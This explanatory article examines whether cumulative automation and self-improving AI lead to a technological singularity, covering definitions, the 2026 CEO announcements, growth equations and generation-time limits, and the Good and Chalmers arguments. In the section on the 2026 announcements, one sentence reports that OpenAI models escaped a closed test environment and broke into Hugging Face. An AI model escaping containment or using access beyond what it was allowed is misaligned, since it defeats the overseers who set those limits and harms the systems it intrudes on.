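# Whether cumulative automation and capability gains converge on a singularity

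## What the claim says and what counts as a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines drive change so fast, or of such an unfamiliar kind, that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. People who expect one usually argue from a feedback loop. Machines already do a growing share of production and, more recently, of research. If they came to do nearly all of both, including designing and building better machines, each round of progress could speed up the next, and a long run of ordinary improvements would end in a break with the past. Sceptics expect the loop to be weak or slow, or to reach some limit early, so that the same improvements produce more of the kind of growth industrial countries already have.

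The disagreement about the singularity is partly about what the word means. Some writers mean a mathematical event, in which a growing quantity becomes infinite on a particular date. Others mean the arrival of minds more capable than human ones, or just some years of very rapid change. A person can expect one of these and think another absurd. Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether "the singularity" is coming because they define it differently.

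### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not quote von Neumann directly. To mathematicians such as Ulam and von Neumann, an "essential" singularity is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. If Ulam chose the term with care, which he may not have, he had unpredictability in mind more than speed.

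Von Neumann did write about acceleration under his own name, in *Can we survive technology?*, a 1955 Fortune essay about the dangers of ordinary technology on a small planet. It argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached a limit of safety rather than technique, because it had always relied on spreading over more territory and larger political units and was running out of room.

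The modern meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had used the word in print since 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity by its cause, the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine amount to one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. Once such minds drive progress, he argued, they can make still better ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. People can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can on living animals, and he argued that superhuman minds would be another step of that size.

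Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Von Neumann seemed to him to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would only get more new technology than it ever properly absorbed.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Kahn (2026) notes in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil added the idea that people would escape the limits of their biological bodies and merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, and he stood by both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

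### Three schools that disagree

By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to classify the people who used it. He identified three schools and attributed a modest core claim and a strong claim to each (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological progress speeds up further progress. Change is faster now than 500 years ago, so people who judge by their own lifetimes expect too little change. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

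Vinge represents the event-horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind from anything better gadgets could bring. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting anything a superhuman mind did would require thinking at its level, just as predicting the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at Deep Blue's level.

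Yudkowsky put himself in the intelligence-explosion school, along with the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design better machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim, which borrows from nuclear physics, is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that ability surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it.

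Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecast for the year 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This conflicts with the event horizon, because it requires predicting what smarter minds will do, which nobody can. It also conflicts with the intelligence explosion, because progress would by then run at the speed of the machines and far outpace the old curve.

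Data could in principle settle the dispute between the explosion school and the smooth-curve forecasts, by showing whether the curves bend sharply upwards or continue as before once AI surpasses human researchers. The unpredictability claim is harder to test and, in its absolute form, probably too strong. For example, a weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. The claim also doesn't imply rapid change, because a world can become incomprehensible slowly.

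### Kinds of growth and four outcomes

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Savings at 7% interest double about every ten years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a million. An exponential curve has no special point, because its percentage growth rate never changes. In everyday speech, though, "exponential" just means "very fast", and Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway".

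In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time in years is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on. That sum never exceeds 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. A singularity in the strict sense is the date at which the quantity in such a model becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote.

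The figures below are illustrative. In every column the quantity takes ten years to double for the first time.

| | Exponential | One-off speed-up | Faster than exponential, no end date | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2nd doubling | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3rd doubling | 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 4th doubling | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 5th doubling | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
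| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 100 | 36 | 29 | just under 20 |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | never | 20 |

Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves produce a singularity at a finite date. In the fourth column of the table, the tenth doubling takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth takes a hundredth as long, but the total time still grows without limit.

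Writers use "singularity" for outcomes of all these shapes. Infinite growth at a finite date can only occur in a model, since no real stock of machines or goods is infinite. Real growth must therefore depart from the model before that date. A believer in hyperbolic growth can literally expect only a period of faster-than-exponential growth, which might last for three doublings (an eightfold increase) or thirty (about a billionfold) before something slows it. The fact that growth must eventually stop therefore settles very little about how large the increase will be.

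A large one-off speed-up is more modest than a singularity. Suppose AI systems replace human researchers and work five times as fast, but their discoveries don't speed up later ones. The pace of progress would jump once and then hold steady, and people would see fifty years of progress in ten.

Another possible outcome is steady progress that passes human ability. Machines improve at the usual rate and cross the human level at some date, so the curve has no kink. Any break is in what the machines can do and in how people live afterwards. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes, deny that there is a "single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there may be no single date at which machines pass us, though there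 could still be a date at which progress speeds up.

In the strict sense, a singularity is infinite growth at a finite date. Other uses of the term share the looser idea of a qualitative break, a change in the pace or kind of development so large that earlier trends and institutions are no longer a guide to what to expect.

### The announcements of 2026

These differences took on some practical importance in 2026, when several heads of technology companies said that the singularity was near or had begun. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the order of events. On 20 May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July, Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity", as he had already said in January. Three days later, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". OpenAI had just disclosed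 that its models had escaped a closed environment during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Altman seems to use "singularity" to mean something gentle, closest to steady progress past human ability. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's picture, in which the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life looks normal. In a June 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. He distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without human help. Quiroz-Gutierrez objects that Altman's usage lets every new capability count as a further sign that the singularity has arrived.

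Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He went through the available definitions and found that none had been met. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that humans have not merged with machines. To check whether a machine surpasses every expert, he took ten tasks from an earlier bet about AI and counted no more than two that current systems can do. This last test is relevant to claims about superhuman ability but doesn't address claims about speed, since research could accelerate greatly with eight of the ten tasks still undone. Marcus thought Hassabis's phrase "foothills" was safer.

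A more specific announcement came in August, when the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Kahn reports that they conceded the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* says they based the claim on a shift in long-term trends, above all in the creation of new firms. Incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled. Kahn also cites an analysis of US Census data in which one-person firms rose 20% from 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. This evidence suggests that tools are letting people start businesses alone. That could be a one-off speed-up, and it falls far short of showing a loop in which machines improve machines.

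Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did offer a definition when he addressed the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up, and says convincing evidence that it had begun appeared in 2026. This answers Marcus's complaint but does not single out one of the four outcomes. Whether people can keep up depends on their abilities as well as on the shape of the growth curve, and even steady exponential growth in the number of discoveries would eventually produce more than anyone could read about.

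The doubters also disagreed about what would count as a singularity. Shivam reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to Altman's expectation that AI would do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That makes automated research the test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. AI could meet Russell's test in some future year without meeting Jackson's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller notices nothing on crossing the horizon.

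### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky also complained that most definitions of the singularity come with no argument. An old FAQ of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, but nothing follows from that definition. The claim that automation and rising capability lead to a break does come with an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

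1. Machines take over the work of research and of production, or nearly all of it.
2. Their output adds to the number or the ability of the machines that do this work.
3. The gains from each round outpace the rising difficulty of the next.
4. No slow input, such as human labour, scarce chips or experiments that take time, holds the loop back.
5. The ceiling on what machines can do is far off, and nobody stops the process before it gets there.

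If all five hold, the pace of change rises well beyond its earlier trend and keeps rising for a long time.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, separates three versions of the loop in the second premise: AI can improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Software could drive one soonest, because each new round requires only training a new model. Chip production has the longest delays, because it requires building factories. If the software loop failed, the argument could still hold, because software and chip technology together, or all three, might be enough.

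Some outcomes also require more of the argument to hold than others. Steady progress past human ability requires no feedback loop, only that present trends last long enough. A one-off speed-up follows if machines take over research, work faster than the people they replace, and don't lose the time they save waiting for something else. Sustained faster-than-exponential growth requires the most, because the gains in every round must outweigh the difficulty of making further progress, and no input can fall behind.

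Vinge described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress. The date was wrong, but the scenario is a clear example of problems getting harder faster than automation improves. On the fifth premise, he was confident that competition would defeat any attempt at a ban.

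When this might happen is a separate question. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that such systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each belief combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. A reader can accept that machines will do more and more of the research but doubt that this will take only a few years.

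The premises concern the pace and kind of change, not whether the result would be good. Vinge thought humanity could go extinct, but he also imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods". Altman expects the result to be "hugely positive". Clark told his audience of economists and bankers to expect great wealth and potentially great peril.

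## The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether improvement can feed on itself without limit depends on how strongly the level of a quantity affects its own speed of growth. Let A stand for such a quantity, for instance the ability of AI systems that do AI research. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the amount A gains per year at a given moment and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p (some papers write r) measures the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples the gain, and if p is 0.5 the gain rises by only about 41%.

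### What the exponent decides

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A grows, so growth is slower than exponential. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, and growth is hyperbolic.

To find the date at which A becomes infinite, turn the equation around. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives a finite total for any p above 1:

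t* = A₀^(1 − p) / (k(p − 1))

When p is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit. A still passes every level eventually, but it does not become infinite in finite time.

If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the formula reduces to 1/(p − 1) years, so the asymptote comes after five years when p is 1.2 and after two years when p is 1.5.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
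| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 | infinite |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 | – |
| 4.9 | 12 | 134 | 312 million | – |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | infinite | – |
| 100 | 2,601 | about 3 × 10^43 | – | – |

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out this family of curves in a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He points out that the asymptote recedes as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only at exactly 1. With the same starting values, an exponent of 1.01 puts the asymptote a century away, and 1.001 puts it a thousand years away.

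Constant exponential growth thus never reaches a singularity. In the table's p = 1 column, every tenfold increase takes 2.3 years, whether from 1 to 10 or from a billion to ten billion, and no finite number of tenfold increases reaches infinity. An essay in Veneer Magazine notes that an exponential on an ordinary linear chart seems about to go vertical wherever the chart ends, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in the 1700s and concluded that the singularity was imminent. Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agrees that the curve looks the same throughout but says its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, a few thousand scientists cared. A doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more. His reply is fair about consequences, but the qualitative break he describes occurs on a curve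 with no special point.

The exponent is also hard to estimate from early data. After one year, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give values of A of 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87, each about 5% larger than the last. Only the exponent of 1.1 leads to a singularity, nine years later. Benchmarks of AI ability are rarely accurate enough to distinguish such cases.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the formula as a bound, so the result can apply even if real growth doesn't follow the equation exactly. If growth is always at least as fast as kA^p for some p above 1, the singularity comes no later than t*. If growth is never more than proportional to A, there is no singularity.

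### A test for any growth curve

Nothing guarantees that feedback follows a power of A at all. Economists favour powers because one adjustable number covers slow and fast growth alike, and models of AI research usually build p from estimates of how well research effort pays and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks which results depend on that choice. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replaces the power with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A), and adds up the times as before:

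t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero for every A from the starting value upward. If f(A) fell to zero somewhere, growth would stop there. Jafari and colleagues use the same test under its mathematical name, the Osgood condition.

Faster-than-exponential growth requires less than a singularity does: the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to eventually exceed every fixed level. If f(A) = A^p, both requirements are met exactly when p is above 1. Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A outgrows every exponential. But the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

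Counting doublings shows why. Starting from A = 2, with time in years, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41, the tenth 0.10 and the hundredth 0.01. These times shrink roughly as they do in the earlier table's column with no end date, so their total has no limit. The first hundred doublings take 4.6 years in total, and about 22,000 occur within ten years. By then A has more than 6,600 digits, but it is still finite, and it stays finite at every later date.

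Ord suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution is then A log A. Kurzweil, the writer who did most to popularise the singularity, reached the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg (2009) recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He argued that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. He tentatively ruled out anything faster, including a singularity in the strict sense, because he found infinite information implausible.

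Ord acknowledges that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Moravec had already found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity, and a modest rise in the difficulty of research would slow growth to an exponential rate or less.

More important in practice, the test concerns the whole curve up to infinity, but data cover only part of it. Jafari and colleagues propose that operators estimate the exponent from logged benchmark scores, by comparing how fast the speed of improvement rises with how fast capability rises, and use the result to certify safety or raise an alarm. Ord's analysis weakens any certificate based on that estimate alone, because the exponent can later cross 1 in either direction. He would count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. Rising growth rates are not conclusive either.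 If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone who had seen only the power equation would think the growth was hyperbolic, but if the pattern continued A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no vertical asymptote.

### Why generation time matters

The equations above treat feedback as continuous, as if any improvement in an AI system immediately made research faster. In practice, people have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI development a step may take months.

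When every step takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, no matter how large the gains, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With p = 2 and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one year in the continuous equation. If the gain A² instead arrives once a year, A grows far faster than exponentially but stays finite, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and reaching about 10 trillion after six years.

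Ord uses "generation time" for the time one turn of the loop takes. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn achieves. In the sixth year of the example, A doubles more than 21 times, so its average doubling time is about 17 days, although a generation still lasts a year. The doubling time will keep falling towards zero without any singularity.

His theorem states that shrinking generations produce a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without bound as the generations multiply. If the total is infinite, only finitely many generations fit before any date, and their finite gains have a finite sum. If A is bounded, it stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. When both conditions hold, the loop completes infinitely many generations by a certain date, and A passes every level before that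 date.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then finish before month 24. If no generation can take less than one month, only five finish by then, and later ones follow at a rate of one a month.

| Generation | Ends in month (always halving) | Ends in month (one-month floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
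| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 23.99998 | 38.5 |
| Infinitely many | 24 | never |

Without the floor, the twentieth generation would last about one minute. The floor removes the singularity, but growth remains very fast. If each generation doubles A, then A grows about 131,000-fold by month 36, compared with eightfold if every generation took 12 months. From the fifth generation on, A grows exponentially, doubling every month.

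Even without a minimum generation length, infinitely many generations need not fit into a finite time. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, each 12 divided by its number in the sequence, shrink towards zero, but a hundred of them take over five years, a million take more than fourteen, and the total grows without limit. If the lengths shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, the total is finite. There is then a singularity even if each generation adds less to A than the one before, so long as the gains still add up to infinity. Whether A has an asymptote therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the generations shorten, though the size of each gain greatly affects how far A gets by any particular date.

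The theorem is simple counting and hard to dispute, but the minimum generation time is open to dispute. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might feed AI progress take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for a better training process, and seconds for a change to the software around a fixed model. The fastest loops alter only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord recommends asking the leading companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

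### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described a loop of this kind four decades earlier. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the trend that hardware costs halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that computer scientists produced this trend, so if machines doubled the size of the computer science community, the halving time would fall to two years.

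He wrote c for the size of the community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. The amount of computing a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and R is the rate of spending on AI. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

0.1733 is ln 2 divided by 4, so computing per dollar doubles every four years if c is fixed at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = 0.1733(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, this is the growth equation with p = 2, and any positive spending makes c infinite at a finite date. If R is 1, enough to match the whole human community within a year at the starting price, this happens after 4.62 years. For R = 0.1 he gives 11.11 years, and for R = 0.01, 21.51 years. (The exact solution puts each date about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing per dollar keeps rising in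 the meantime.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give R = 0.1, and the model would reach infinity 11 years later.

Ord illustrates the model with round numbers. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the example above with longer generations, and the same objection applies. Solomonoff's equations are continuous and set no minimum time for designing a faster chip and building the factory to make it. They also assume that a given amount of work always produces the same percentage improvement, whereas keeping the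 trend going has taken more and more labour and capital. Solomonoff saw part of the problem himself. Costs had kept falling only because valves gave way to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits, and for technologies nobody had yet discovered he had "only a faith based on performance of the past".

### How the choice of scale changes the picture

All this assumes that A can be expressed as a number, and there is no agreed way to do that for intelligence. Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more capable, they could still disagree about the size of the difference, and the shape of the curve depends on that size.

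The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. If A doubles every year, its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 every year. The same progress can therefore look linear or exponential depending on the scale, which easily confuses people. In chess, for example, the standard measure of strength is the Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, scaled so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, and therefore roughly exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. Ord sees no clear reason to call either scale the true one.

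Broader measures of progress also depend on the choice of scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a set probability of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs. This time horizon has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. If the growth is exponential, an index built on the logarithm of the time horizon would show steady linear progress from the same test results.

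*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) presents a model that shows which conclusions still hold after such a change. Each unit of knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, by a fixed factor, so V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, W grows linearly and V exponentially. If computers do all the work instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed. In that case, if W starts at 0 and V at 1, and people would have added one unit of knowledge a year, both quantities become infinite at the end of the first year. W grows much more slowly than V, however, and is still below 14 when V reaches a million, about 30 seconds before the year ends.

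Rescaling a measure of ability leaves the date of the asymptote unchanged, provided the old and new measures each go to infinity whenever the other does. It can alter the exponent, the doubling time, and whether growth is faster than exponential. Generation times stay the same because they are measured in calendar time. The order of systems by ability also stays the same, as does the date on which one overtakes another. Jafari and colleagues state that their estimate of the exponent is unaffected by any order-preserving rescaling of individual test scores, but this can't be right. Growth that is exponential on one scale has an exponent of 1, and on the logarithm of that scale it has an exponent of 0.

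Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. As a machine's reliability rises from 90% to 99% to 100%, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to infinity, even though reliability itself stays finite. Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity created by the choice of measure, and he suspects that the METR time horizon is partly of this type. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the tasks in the test, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity. A similar doubt applies to effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks with no clear way to mark answers.

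### What a model's infinity means

Some economists reject such equations altogether because no real stock can become infinite. Sandberg quotes a paper that follows the economist Robert Solow in holding that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and that therefore excludes exponents above 1. Sandberg thinks this standard is too strict for a model. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities where two point masses meet, but astronomers use it successfully everywhere else. A growth model that produces an infinity may likewise fit better than the alternatives until it fails. Solomonoff treated his own result this way, taking "infinity" after 11 years to mean growth of at least a hundredfold.

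How much growth a model can describe before it fails depends heavily on p. If the curves that start at 1 with k = 1 per year each break down one month before their asymptotes, A will have grown 12-fold with p = 2, 576-fold with p = 1.5, and nearly 800-million-fold with p = 1.2. Weaker feedback delays the asymptote but leaves less of the growth to the final moments, so more of it could happen before the model fails. A large exponent and an early asymptote are therefore poor guides to the size of the change.

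What happens near the asymptote depends on the model. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which wealth and invention rise more than proportionally with population. In this model, resources would run short before growth reached infinity, and growth would then turn into collapse unless an innovation loosened the constraint and started a new cycle. Each cycle would be shorter than the last, so innovations would have to arrive ever faster, which raises the problem of unbounded acceleration again.

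Ord expects that, for AI, the generation time will reach its limit first. In the sequence he finds plausible, progress begins at the exponential rate set by human researchers, then speeds up as machines take over the work and the loop shortens. Once the loop can shorten no further, growth settles into a second, much steeper exponential if each turn still multiplies A by a constant factor. That exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. Only the middle period of acceleration would resemble the hyperbolic models, and its length depends on how far the generation time can fall.

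## The argument from machines that design better machines

A growth equation that leads to infinity needs a separate reason to think that machines will follow it, and I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, offered one in a single paragraph. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected such a machine by 2000 and thought that human survival depended on building one early.

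The first step is sound if better designers can always produce better designs. A machine that designs better than any person can design a better machine than any that people could build. People built the first such machine, so its successor can surpass it, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. But the argument doesn't establish how much better each machine will be, and an endless series of improvements can add up to very little, so Good's definition doesn't justify his word "unquestionably".

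### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

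1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will soon lead to AI+.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking that capacity does not count as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

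Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. A different weakness of the evolutionary argument is that intelligence may be extremely unlikely to evolve. People would still find that it had evolved on their planet, because otherwise nobody would be there to notice.

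The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Neither is brain emulation by itself, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading AI systems use machine learning, so the premise seems more plausible than it did in 2010. It could still be false if human ability were close to some upper limit, but it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had just reached that point.

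Good's intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. Chalmers's argument for this relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence yields at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument could work even if the thesis held for only a hundred or so generations within one class of systems.

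### When each gain is half the last

Suppose a system with an intelligence of 100 designs a successor that is 10% better. If the thesis holds, each later gain is also at least 10%. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares these two cases with a third in which the gains shrink more slowly.

| Generation | Every gain 10% | Each gain nine-tenths of the last | Each gain half the last |
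|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 119.9 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 129.6 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 148.2 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 187.6 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 263.7 | 121.4 |
| Ceiling | none | 265.1 | 121.4 |

If each gain is half the one before, infinitely many generations end about 21% above the starting point. Shorter generations would only bring the system to that ceiling sooner. The middle column may be more worrying for someone who expects a singularity, because shrinking each gain by just one-tenth caps the total at 2.65 times the start. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as one possible mark of superintelligence. Steady 10% gains pass it in the 49th generation. Shrinking gains can reach it only if each is at least about 98% as large as the one before.

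The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains has a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, that the definition of δ already excludes shrinking gains. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the required successors can exist. Chalmers conceded that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that no commentator had examined it. As a fallback, he argued that even if machines could not think much better than people, they could be faster and more numerous, and that a system that did five years of the Manhattan Project's work in one second would be far beyond us. This is plausible, but it describes a large speed-up rather than machines that keep getting better at designing machines.

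He gives little evidence for the thesis itself. He observes that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks showed how much depends on the thesis by replacing machines with teachers in Good's paragraph. In this version, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Good's wording fits both teachers and machines, so support for the machine version has to come from some fact about machines.

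### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to supply such facts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out Bostrom's model before criticising it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

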